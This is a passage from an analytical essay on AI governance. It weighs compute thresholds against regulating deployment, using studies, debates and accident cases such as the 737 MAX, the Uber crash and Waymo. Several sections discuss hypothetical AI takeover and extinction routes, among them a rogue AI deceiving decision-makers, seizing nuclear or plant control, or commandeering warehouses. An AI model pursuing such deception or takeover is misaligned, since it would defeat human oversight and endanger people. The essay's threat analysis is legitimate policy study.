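The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, concludes that such amplification "threatens to break" the whole approach of regulating by training compute. He says the main limit on amplification is that many current techniques reach a plateau, after which extra computation achieves nothing. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount might be unable to use most of it. One reason is that even a million attempts don't help a model that has no chance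 of completing the task in any single attempt. Ord expects that raising a plateau takes substantial work by skilled researchers.

Cost also limits the use of extra inference, because whoever wants it pays for it on every task, while a developer pays for training only once. A hostile government could afford to run a model at thousands of times the normal cost much more easily than a lone criminal could.

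One response is to count both training and inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) calls it prudent to include inference in any measure of performance, but Ord thinks a threshold that included inference would face serious problems. Before release, a developer doesn't know whether a customer will run the model for a second or a month. If the developer has published the weights, nobody tracks how much inference compute the model uses.

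A regulator could instead give models ample computation and test what they can do. Heim and Koessler want tests to cover a model with all its later enhancements, but they would test only models that have crossed the compute threshold. They suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower than otherwise necessary, to leave room for future improvements. In 2024, they doubted that post-training improvements would let a model skip several generations of scaling. The tenfold saving Epoch AI describes is consistent with that forecast, but it could use up the whole margin.

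### Distilled copies and open models

Developers can also pass ability from a large model to a small one through distillation, which means training the small "student" model to reproduce answers from the large "teacher". *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, explains that a student trained with fewer than 10^25 operations may be nearly as capable as a teacher trained with more. The firm adds that a developer might not avoid the EU rules this way, because the AI Act also allows classification on other grounds, such as test results.

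When a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers, it is unclear how much of the teacher's computation should count towards the student's total. Counting only the operations used to generate the answers adds little. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a teacher with 405 billion parameters would use about 8 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens, or around 2% of what Meta used to train its Llama model of that size. Counting the teacher's own training would push almost any student over the compute threshold, even one that had learned very little.

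Distillation needs a capable teacher model, so it spreads existing abilities but does not explain how they first appear. How long they take to spread matters to a regulator of the largest models. The best available evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models on its index by an average of four months. Its estimate in an earlier edition was three months.

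The gap in hacking ability looks wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and concluded that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that still holds, the four-month gap could be closer to eight months.

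These figures reflect access more than compute. An open model can be well above the threshold, as the largest Llama 3 model is, and its developer then has the same duties as any other. More relevantly, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. These models usually take much less compute to train than frontier models. One with 30 billion parameters, for example, would take about 6.5 × 10^24 operations to train on 36 trillion tokens, which is below the EU threshold.

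On this evidence, a rule that covers only the largest models would give the public roughly a year from when a new general ability appears to when it reaches models the rule does not cover. This estimate is rough because it rests on broad tests, and developers may find it easier to copy exam skills than the ability to carry out a long attack.

### Small models built for one job

Dangerous abilities plausibly appear first in the general-purpose models trained with the most compute, but specialised scientific models don't follow even that pattern. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes the standard example, a system that researchers normally used to find medicines and avoid toxic molecules. When they reversed the goal, it generated 40,000 toxic candidates in less than six hours on their company's own server. These included known chemical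 weapons and new molecules that the system predicted to be even more toxic.

This system used far too little compute to reach any general compute threshold. But its output was a list of designs with predicted properties, and the researchers made none of them. A predicted poison may turn out to be harmless, unstable or impossible to make. Doing harm with a real one still requires controlled ingredients, a laboratory, practical skill and a way of exposing people to it. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can make one step of a dangerous project much quicker. It doesn't show how much easier the whole project becomes, since the later steps may be harder.

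Biden's order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes and proteins. This threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) noted that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it by a factor of six, and that many others were within a factor of ten of it. Hooker saw no sign that these models were decidedly riskier than earlier generations, and suggested that the threshold might be too low.

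A developer could also avoid the definition, and fall under the general threshold instead, by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Galactica-120B, a model trained on scientific text, could work with biological sequences but probably would not have counted as a biological model.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds for general-purpose models but are unsure about them for specialised biological tools. They point out that researchers have not established how these tools' abilities grow with compute, and that data quality matters much more for them. The tools also need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to many laboratories. Heim and Koessler are a little more open to a threshold for language models trained on large amounts of biological data, but the evidence there is also scarce.

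Compute is therefore a poor measure of danger in this field. The 10^23 threshold covered large protein models with no clear added danger, while a much smaller chemistry model that could propose nerve agents fell outside the category altogether. For specialised models, regulators would do better to look at what the training data covers and what the tool is for.

### Hooker's critique and the reply

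Hooker's essay covers much more than biology, and it calls compute thresholds, as governments have designed them, "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds its own language models. Cohere turned her argument into a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

Her most direct complaint is that no government's policy explains why danger should begin at 10^25 or 10^26 operations rather than at some higher or lower figure. She doesn't think researchers could explain it either, because they cannot reliably predict the scale at which a model will acquire a particular skill. Code generation has improved quite predictably with compute, but many other abilities have not.

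She also shows that small models often beat big ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and on one public leaderboard the best daily score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. These comparisons use parameter counts, though, so they are stronger evidence against judging a model by size than against judging it by compute.

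In another of her examples, which bears directly on compute, two models have identical training compute but only one has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them the same, although the model without safety training is much more likely to help with a harmful request.

Heim and Koessler replied later in 2024 that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds are for. They want a threshold mainly to select models for testing, and the tests would reveal the difference between Hooker's two models. They also point out that both the American order and the EU Act directed regulators to keep their thresholds up to date.

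This answers the complaint about harmless models above the threshold, because a false alarm leads only to some paperwork and a round of tests. It is a weaker answer for dangerous models below the threshold, which will go untested if the threshold decides which models get tested. Updating the threshold helps only if regulators do it often. At the sixfold rate of progress, a threshold that started with a tenfold safety margin would lose it in about 16 months.

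Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with a relative one. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10% of models, ranked on an index that combines compute with other measures, including tests for the specific risks that worry the government. Heim and Koessler also mention a moving threshold, perhaps a tenth of the compute of the largest existing model.

A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but it works badly for some dangers. Hooker compares it to the EU's poverty line, which rises with average incomes. Poverty measured that way is relative, but the ability to help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when every other model has it too. A model in the top 5% one year could be in the middle two years later and still have all its dangerous skills. Ranking models on her index also requires test results for many of them, which brings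 back the expense that the compute filter was meant to avoid.

A workable compromise would keep the compute threshold as an automatic trigger and let regulators add smaller models for specific reasons, such as a high score on a public hacking test, training on the outputs of a very capable model, or training data on dangerous organisms. This would catch more of the models described above than the threshold alone, but it would still miss a model that nobody outside its developer had noticed.

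### Poor measure, or wrong target?

Most of these weaknesses of compute do not support the deployment view, although people often cite them as evidence for it. When Hooker writes that small models are becoming more capable and riskier, she assumes that capability matters and objects that the law uses the wrong measure of it. If a model's abilities made no difference until someone connected it to a physical system such as a pump, it wouldn't matter whether those abilities had taken 10^24 operations or 10^26.

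The two objections also call for different remedies. If compute is a bad measure of capability, regulators should look for a better one, which might cover many more models than they do today. If capability is a bad guide to harm, better capability tests won't help much, and the duties should fall on whoever connects a model to a physical or critical system.

Hooker makes one argument of the second kind, which is that a threshold treats risk as a property of a single model, while real products chain several models together and give them tools. The whole system may be able to do something that none of its models could do alone. A regulator who examined the models one by one would miss this, even with a perfect measure of capability. The argument supports examining whole systems, whether or not they control machinery.

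The drug-discovery experiment fits both objections. People who think capability matters most can say that a compute threshold would have missed a dangerous model. Supporters of the deployment view can answer that the system produced 40,000 designs in an afternoon but hurt nobody, because it had no means of making the molecules.

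## Why might serious harm require control of physical or critical systems?

Supporters of the deployment view regard the drug-discovery system as typical of AI models in general. Their argument has four steps:

1. A model only produces outputs, such as text, program code or control signals.
2. An output causes large-scale harm only if something acts on it.
3. The things that can cause such harm, including weapons, laboratories and power grids, are few and expensive, and the law already restricts who may use them.
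4. The connection to one of these things therefore decides how much harm a model can do, so legal duties belong there.

The claim that something must act on a model's output before it can cause serious harm depends on what "something" includes. If it means only machines or critical systems, the claim may be false, because people can also act on what a model tells them. If it includes people, the claim is almost certainly true, but it is then much less plausible that access is limited, because there are many people and they are easy to reach.

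### Ng's electric motors

In his statement to the Senate forum, Andrew Ng compares AI models to motors, describing Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor as a technology and a blender or an electric car as an application. Engineers can list what might go wrong with a blender, but motors have too many uses for anyone to do the same for motors in general. Ng sees a model in a company's data centre, before any customer can use it, as "essentially a piece of math". It becomes an application when engineers build it into a product, such as software for medical diagnosis.

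In the analogy, horsepower stands for training compute. A 100-horsepower motor suits an electric car and a 2-horsepower motor suits a powerful blender, but either could go into a dangerous medical device, an armed drone or the machinery of a bioweapons laboratory. Similarly, a small or large model could give bad medical advice, generate disinformation or control a weapon. Ng wants governments to regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons, which they can do without knowing the motor's horsepower.

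Access to dangerous equipment is also the last of three steps in Ng's hypothetical estimate of extinction risk, which covers the next 100 years. One of the world's top AI systems would have to adopt a goal that involves killing everyone (less than 0.1%, in his estimate). The other leading systems would have to fail to notice or stop it (less than 1%). It would then have to gain the means (less than 1%). He multiplies the three:

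0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million

This multiplication is correct only if each figure is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have already happened. An AI system that had outwitted all its rivals would probably be unusually good at getting hold of weapons. If the last two probabilities were 20% instead of 1%, the result would be 1 in 25,000, or 400 times higher. Ng says he only wants to illustrate the method and that his assumptions are debatable. His only evidence for the last step is the safeguards that already surround nuclear weapons and similar tools.

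### Does intelligence bring physical power?

Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, that intelligence alone does not give a machine physical power and that machines need people to maintain them. In a summary for the university, Tess Malone writes that AI "cannot survive or act in the physical world on its own". The summary recommends separate rules for each field instead of one general AI law. For example, doctors would oversee medical AI, and lawyers would handle AI and copyright.

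Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, so an AI system that killed its maintenance staff would soon stop working. This is a serious obstacle to an AI outliving humanity, but much less of one to an AI causing a single disaster, because a model that sends a fatal command to a chemical plant needs its servers only long enough to send it.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee develops the argument about physical power further in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his Understanding AI review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Lee accepts more of their case than most critics do. He expects rapid progress towards machines more intelligent than people and agrees that developers can't reliably design a model to share human values. He thinks their weakest claim is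 that such a machine would gain enough power over the physical world to kill everyone.

One of Lee's reasons is that thinking can't replace experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Lee replies that living things, like wars and elections, are too complex for anyone to predict by reasoning alone, however intelligent they are. A superintelligence would have to test its ideas in the real world, which is slow and often goes wrong. He points out that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say evolution and AI training produce results nobody could have predicted.

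Lee also thinks a rogue AI would start from a weak position. Two chess players begin with the same pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, but governments and large companies already control most of the resources that matter. The physicists of the Manhattan Project could work out how to build an atomic bomb, but only a government could mobilise the resources to enrich uranium, and none of the physicists ended the war with much political power. People could also use other AI models to help them resist a rogue AI, since Lee expects rival companies to match any leading model within a few months.

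In the comments on an earlier Understanding AI post, Lee considers what an AI could do with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. To build a robot army, it would need large factories. These usually require permits, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would probably realise what they were making, and some would report it. Building the factory on a remote island would first require ports and airports. Lee's preferred safeguard is for humans to keep control of the physical world.

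Most of these obstacles only matter if the AI has to build everything itself. A commenter on the same post suggests that a rogue AI could take over an Amazon warehouse and send any product to any address, because the staff follow the computer's instructions. Another points out that someone with a remote job can earn money online and use it to hire people in a city they have never visited. An AI could do the same. Neither example comes close to world conquest, but poisoning a city's water would not require it. Lee makes a good case that a rogue AI would struggle to raise an army, but he gives much less reason to think it could not misuse a plant that already exists.

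The physical obstacles may also shrink. According to Lee's earlier post, few, if any, robots can repair overhead power lines or replace failing servers. A paper from RAND, an American research organisation, warns that combining advanced robots with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) could add to national security risks. The paper still expects the benefits of advanced robots to outweigh their risks. If robots become able to maintain data centres and power lines, Mueller's point about maintenance will no longer hold. A government that accepts the deployment view therefore has to keep track of what robots can do, even if the models that control them stay the same.

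### RAND's study of human extinction

A different RAND team examined whether an AI could kill everyone and what it would need to do so, but not whether it would try. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team then looked for a scenario that would disprove this. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains the reasoning in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American).

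The RAND study begins with nuclear war. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), it considers three ways that AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could grant AI some control by giving it a role in launch decisions. AI could gain control through people by deceiving those who make the decisions, with disinformation or false technical data. Or it could seize control of the weapons, most likely through computer networks.

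The team concluded that the explosions, ash and radiation from nuclear weapons would not lead to human extinction, even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

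The team found extinction by pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, including those in communities that had cut themselves off. The team thought that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with close to 100% lethality, and that AI could spread it quickly around the world. But the AI would then have to find and kill the isolated survivors while the people who keep power stations and data centres running were also dying. The team could not establish that extinction by this route is likely, but did not rule it out.

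The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world produces each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND calls this a true extinction threat that might disprove its hypothesis. But an AI would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale and hide it from international monitors, and RAND says it is unclear how an AI would do so.

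Across the three scenarios, RAND found that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- integration with key cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery that computers control;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover what it is doing.

Vermeer says an AI that lacked any of the four would fail. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build one that has all four, perhaps unintentionally.

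The RAND study supports the deployment view on an important point, because it treats control of physical systems as necessary for extinction. But that control isn't decisive, since the objective and the skill at deception both come from the AI, and RAND does not consider extinction plausible unless a person or an AI is deliberately trying to cause it.

Extinction is also a much stricter standard than catastrophe. Vermeer writes that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society "was not enough for us". By that measure, a disease that killed more than eight billion people and left 800,000 alive would not count. Many of RAND's conditions do not apply to smaller disasters.

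| RAND's condition | An AI alone causes extinction | Terrorists use a model to kill thousands | A faulty model runs a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful objective | The AI must have it | The terrorists have it | Not needed |
| Integration with physical systems | The AI must have or gain it | Not needed if people do the physical work | The operator has already provided it |
| Survival without human maintainers | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
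| Persuasion or deception | Needed | Not needed from the model | Not needed |

At the chemical plant, the connection is the only one of the four conditions that matters, and the deployment view describes the danger very well. In the terrorist case, the model doesn't have to meet any of the conditions, because people supply the motive and the labour. The risk then depends on how much the model's help adds to what they could have done anyway, and judging that requires evidence about people who use models as advisers.

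In the discussion of Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, one participant argues against RAND that an AI that had taken control of society would have billions of years to kill everyone. It could order some people to kill others, or invent a reason for them to make weapons. If this is right, the difficulty of finding every survivor of one quick disaster matters much less. But the argument assumes that the AI has already taken control and would keep it, and Lee and Mueller doubt that it could take control.

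### Safety outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want most safeguards outside the model, but they don't claim that harm requires machinery. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing the context in which it is used.

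Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to look at a document. The danger is in the attachment, which the model writing the email does not have access to, and nothing in the text itself is malicious. So a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

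They make a similar point about biological weapons. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology, so ensuring that a model never helped would mean making it refuse all work in bioengineering. As with the drug-discovery system's poisons, the physical work would be harder than finding the information. Ng compares this to asking ChatGPT how to win an Olympic medal. It can recommend a good coach and hard training, but winning is still very difficult.

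Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attackers use a model's outputs. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, work just as well whether a person or a model wrote the message. They make an exception for outputs that are harmful in themselves, such as sexual images of children, which they think developers should train models to refuse to produce. The essay is mainly about misuse, and they say its argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures.

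Supporters of the deployment view can use this essay to argue that a regulator should look beyond the model, but it doesn't show that serious harm requires control of a physical or critical system. A phishing email harms a person through an ordinary inbox, and the sender may only want the money in a bank account.

The phishing example also becomes less convincing as models take on longer tasks. A model that only writes an email has little information about the crime. If it also studies the victim, takes over the account, steals the data and covers its tracks, it has most of the context needed to recognise the attack. A careful criminal could still split the work between sessions so that none reveals the whole plan. But a developer who knows that a model can do the whole job knows something important about that model, regardless of who uses it.

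Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They want outside experts to test whether models can automate this kind of attack, so that defenders get an early warning. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements in favour of either are unhelpful. This is a better rule than Narayanan and Kapoor's title, "AI safety is not a model property", and it is compatible with most of what they recommend.

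### Strengthening society's defences

The writer Derek Thompson argued that AI has dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, including bans on the release of some products. In a 2026 reply in AI as Normal Technology, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend investing in resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks.

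They judge how extraordinary a measure is by whether it responds to harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Restrictions on what AI companies can release may do all three. They think such a measure can still be right, but it needs a stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists.

They also doubt that restrictions on models would work for long. Controls on nuclear weapons have required decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force. Governments could enforce them, at least partly, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no comparable bottleneck, because the main techniques are widely known and rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous abilities away from the public, governments would have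 to license new models, restrict open-weight ones and limit access to commercial services. If these measures delayed the spread of such abilities by only a few months, they would rather put the effort into better defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, because companies have to develop products, reorganise work and comply with regulations. But they acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without doing any of this, which weakens the deployment view. Permits and costs do little to stop a criminal who breaks into equipment that already exists.

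The concession also undermines an early warning sign that Ng proposed. He expected drug companies to be using AI to produce many new cures quickly and cheaply before terrorists could easily use it to make biological weapons. But drug companies must test a cure and win approval before selling it, and terrorists need no approval, so the first clear sign of danger could be an attack.

Whether resilience is enough depends on how fast defenders can work. If the ability to attack industrial controllers spreads in six months, and a water company needs five years to replace its vulnerable equipment, attackers will have more than four years to exploit that equipment. In 2023, Ng was fairly optimistic about defenders' chances, because making software flaws easier to find also makes them easier to fix. But he saw a realistic danger when the two sides have unequal tools, such as when a hostile state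 uses advanced AI against a regional bank. A small water company could be in the same position.

Even a delay of a few months is therefore valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare, and they consider voluntary commitments by companies to allow such tests a fairly mild intervention. Anthropic gave Mythos first to organisations that would use it to repair software, for a similar purpose. On this point Narayanan and Kapoor are close to a moderate supporter of the scale view, although they would strongly oppose a licence for every new model.

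### Where the motor analogy fails

A motor stays in the machine its buyer chose until somebody takes it out. An AI system with internet access may be able to write programs, open accounts and contact people, so the customer who installs it chooses only its first connections. Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) describe companies as shifting their efforts towards general systems that can act and pursue goals on their own. Only intrusion tests can show whether such a system can get into machinery without permission.

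A motor also can't advise its owner. It could turn a centrifuge in a bioweapons laboratory, but the owner could easily buy another. A model that supplies knowledge the laboratory's staff lack may be much harder to replace. Ng's comparison with the Olympic medal is a reasonable reply as long as advice makes little difference to someone without practical skill, but that could change as models get better at teaching.

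Both differences make a model's capability matter more than horsepower does in Ng's analogy. A 100-horsepower motor can't get itself into a weapon any more than a 2-horsepower one can, but a more capable model may well be better at finding a weakness in a network or explaining a difficult laboratory procedure. The chance that a model's output reaches something dangerous can therefore depend on the model itself, which the analogy leaves out.

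The nuclear example also shows that governments don't always wait for an application before they regulate. They control enriched uranium before anyone has built it into a weapon or a power station, because it is scarce and a bomb cannot work without it. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that AI models are much harder to control than uranium. But that is a reason to doubt that regulating models would work well, and it doesn't show that only applications can be dangerous.

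The analogy works best when people grant a model control. An engineer who builds a model into the dosing equipment at a waterworks chooses the pump, the maximum dose and the alarms, and the model's developer may know nothing about any of them. Accident records are the right place to learn how such arrangements fail. A regulator who knew only the model's training compute could tell very little about whether the dosing system was safe.

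The strong deployment view, that AI cannot cause a catastrophe unless it controls a physical or critical system, is wrong because people can do the physical work. The moderate version is still defensible if it accounts for the connections a model can make for itself and the people whose abilities it can increase. Most duties would still belong to the operators of dangerous equipment. But before anyone connected a model to equipment, a regulator would have to test whether it could replace scarce expertise or gain access to systems without permission.

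## What harm has followed when software was given physical control?

The deployment view is strongest where operators have given software control of a physical system, because the risk then depends on how much damage the software's errors can do. Accident investigators have studied this closely for aircraft and cars. In their two best-known cases, the software was far too small or too simple to reach any compute threshold.

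### The Boeing 737 MAX

The deadliest example is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. MCAS was not AI, since it followed rules written by engineers and was not trained on data. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The most detailed account of the causes is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff.

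Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design that sat low to the ground. To make room, it mounted them further forward and higher up, which made the nose tend to rise too far in some manoeuvres. If a wing meets the air at too steep an angle, it loses lift and the aircraft stalls. To help prevent this, the MCAS software moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated a steep angle, and it could do this repeatedly.

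Every MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights the sensor gave falsely high readings, so the software kept pushing the nose down when there was no stall to prevent. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that investigators traced the false readings in the Indonesian case to a badly calibrated replacement sensor.

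Boeing relied on the pilots to step in. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the airlines or their pilots about this test. Boeing also got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The Indonesian crew therefore had to work out within seconds what was wrong with a system their manual didn't mention.

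After the first crash, the FAA estimated that if Boeing never repaired the software, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, killing 2,900 people, even if 99 pilots in 100 responded correctly. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more in the five months between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. If the predicted risk was the same for every aircraft and constant over time, the chance of a crash in that period was less than 2%, even if all 387 had flown for the full five months. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed at the end of it, probably because the FAA had been much too optimistic about the pilots, though it may have just been very unlucky.

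Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, and the FAA then required its MCAS flight-control software to use data from two sensors. Every aircraft had the same design flaw, but it became dangerous only when that aircraft's own sensor failed. The delay between the crashes limited the harm because it gave regulators time to ground the rest of the fleet.

The case also shows a weakness in regulating how systems are used, the remedy that supporters of the deployment view prefer. Few products face stricter rules on their use than airliners, yet Boeing and the FAA both concluded after the first crash that the certification of MCAS had complied with those rules. Boeing had identified the possibility of false sensor readings but left it out of a key failure analysis. A duty on the operator or manufacturer of a critical system achieves little if nobody has to test the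 system with faulty inputs.

### The Uber death in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a test car fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency, published the official investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

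KJZZ (2018), an Arizona radio station, reported from the preliminary findings that the car's system detected Herzberg six seconds before impact but determined that emergency braking was needed only 1.3 seconds before. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour. At that speed it would travel about 105 metres in six seconds but only 23 metres in 1.3 seconds, which is roughly the distance a car needs to stop under hard braking.

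In between, the software did not consistently classify her as a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and it predicted her path wrongly. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but KQED reported that it was switched off. Uber's system was also not designed to warn the operator of a possible collision.

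That left the operator, who was looking down at her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. The system controlled only one car, so only one person died. The human override failed, as it had on the two airliners. Someone expected to correct fast software needs a warning, enough time to act and some idea of what the software is doing.

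More capable software would probably have saved Herzberg, because it would have recognised a person crossing the road. This is a problem for the view that risk comes from model scale, at least where operators give software control. That view fits the worry that a chat-window model might be too good at something, such as attacking networks, but software that drives a car is more often dangerous because it makes mistakes a more capable system would avoid.

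### Driverless cars today

Official data now cover enough automated-driving crashes to show what most of them look like. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes in which an automated system was driving at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA analyst Wiacek (2026) examined 1,493 such crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*.

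In most crashes with the automated system engaged, the system's control of the vehicle played a minor part. The automated vehicle was standing still in about 60% of them. In 97% of rear-end collisions involving cars and other light vehicles, another vehicle ran into the automated one. Only 21 of the 1,437 light-vehicle crashes were single-vehicle accidents in which the vehicle hit a pedestrian or an animal head-on. The analysis doesn't count injuries or deaths.

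Cars with no safety driver ready to take over accounted for 5% of the light-vehicle crashes in these records in 2021 and 89% in the first half of 2025. Reported crashes rose from 65 in 2021 to 495 in 2024, but this doesn't show that the cars became more dangerous. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

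Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, says its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. By its own comparison, they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841. That works out to about 185 such crashes, against about 1,025 for human drivers. Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

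Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, though Quartz (2026) reports that the underlying research has passed peer review. It also reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Even allowing generously for this, the record is good evidence that giving software control of a dangerous machine can reduce deaths. The job itself partly limits the harm, since the roads are mostly low-speed, each car carries only a few people, and a car whose software can't handle a situation can usually stop, which an airliner in flight cannot do.

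### Drones with small models

Weapons differ from the other cases because the harm is intended. Many small attack drones in Ukraine send video to a human pilot by radio, and jamming often breaks the link just before the drone reaches its target. A small vision model on the drone can track the target and finish the approach. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

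These models have to be small because a cheap drone has little computing power on board. Regulators who looked only for large training runs would miss them. One drone can do only limited harm because it carries a small explosive charge, its battery limits its range, and a person usually chooses the target. These constraints don't limit the total harm, because an army can build more drones.

### Large models inside robots

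All the software described so far did one narrow job. Robotics researchers now also put large general-purpose models in charge of machines, using **vision-language-action models**. These turn a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the red cup in the sink", into motion:

1. Software divides the camera image into small squares and converts each square, and each piece of the instruction, into a list of numbers.
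2. A neural network processes all of these lists together. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the internet, so it can connect the words "red cup" with the right part of the picture.
3. The network then produces numbers that describe a movement, where a chatbot would produce the next word. For a typical robot arm there are seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.
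4. A controller turns these numbers into commands for the motors. The arm moves a little, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats, often several times a second.

In one common design, each number can take 256 values. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres in either direction per step, neighbouring values are about 0.4 millimetres apart. Some newer models produce a short stretch of smooth movement at once.

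A robot like this can hurt people by moving too hard or too fast, and a limit on the motors can prevent that whatever the model outputs. But the limit can't prevent harm from a gentle, precise movement, such as putting a bottle of bleach among the soft drinks.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in 2025, tests for the second kind of mistake. The researchers built scenarios from hospital injury reports and from pictures of real scenes, which they altered with image-generation software to make them hazardous. They measured how often models agreed with people about what a robot should do. The highest agreement was 84.3%, when the researchers gave the model a "constitution", a list of rules they had generated automatically from real-world data. Agreement was lower with rules written by people or with no rules.

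The best model therefore disagreed with people about one time in six. The scenarios concentrate on hazards that a household robot might meet only occasionally, so this figure is not an accident rate. The benchmark also tests a model's judgement, not the movement of a real arm. Still, the result suggests that relying on the model's judgement as the only safeguard would have been unwise in 2025. Larger models may well have better judgement.

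### RAND's warning about hijacked robots

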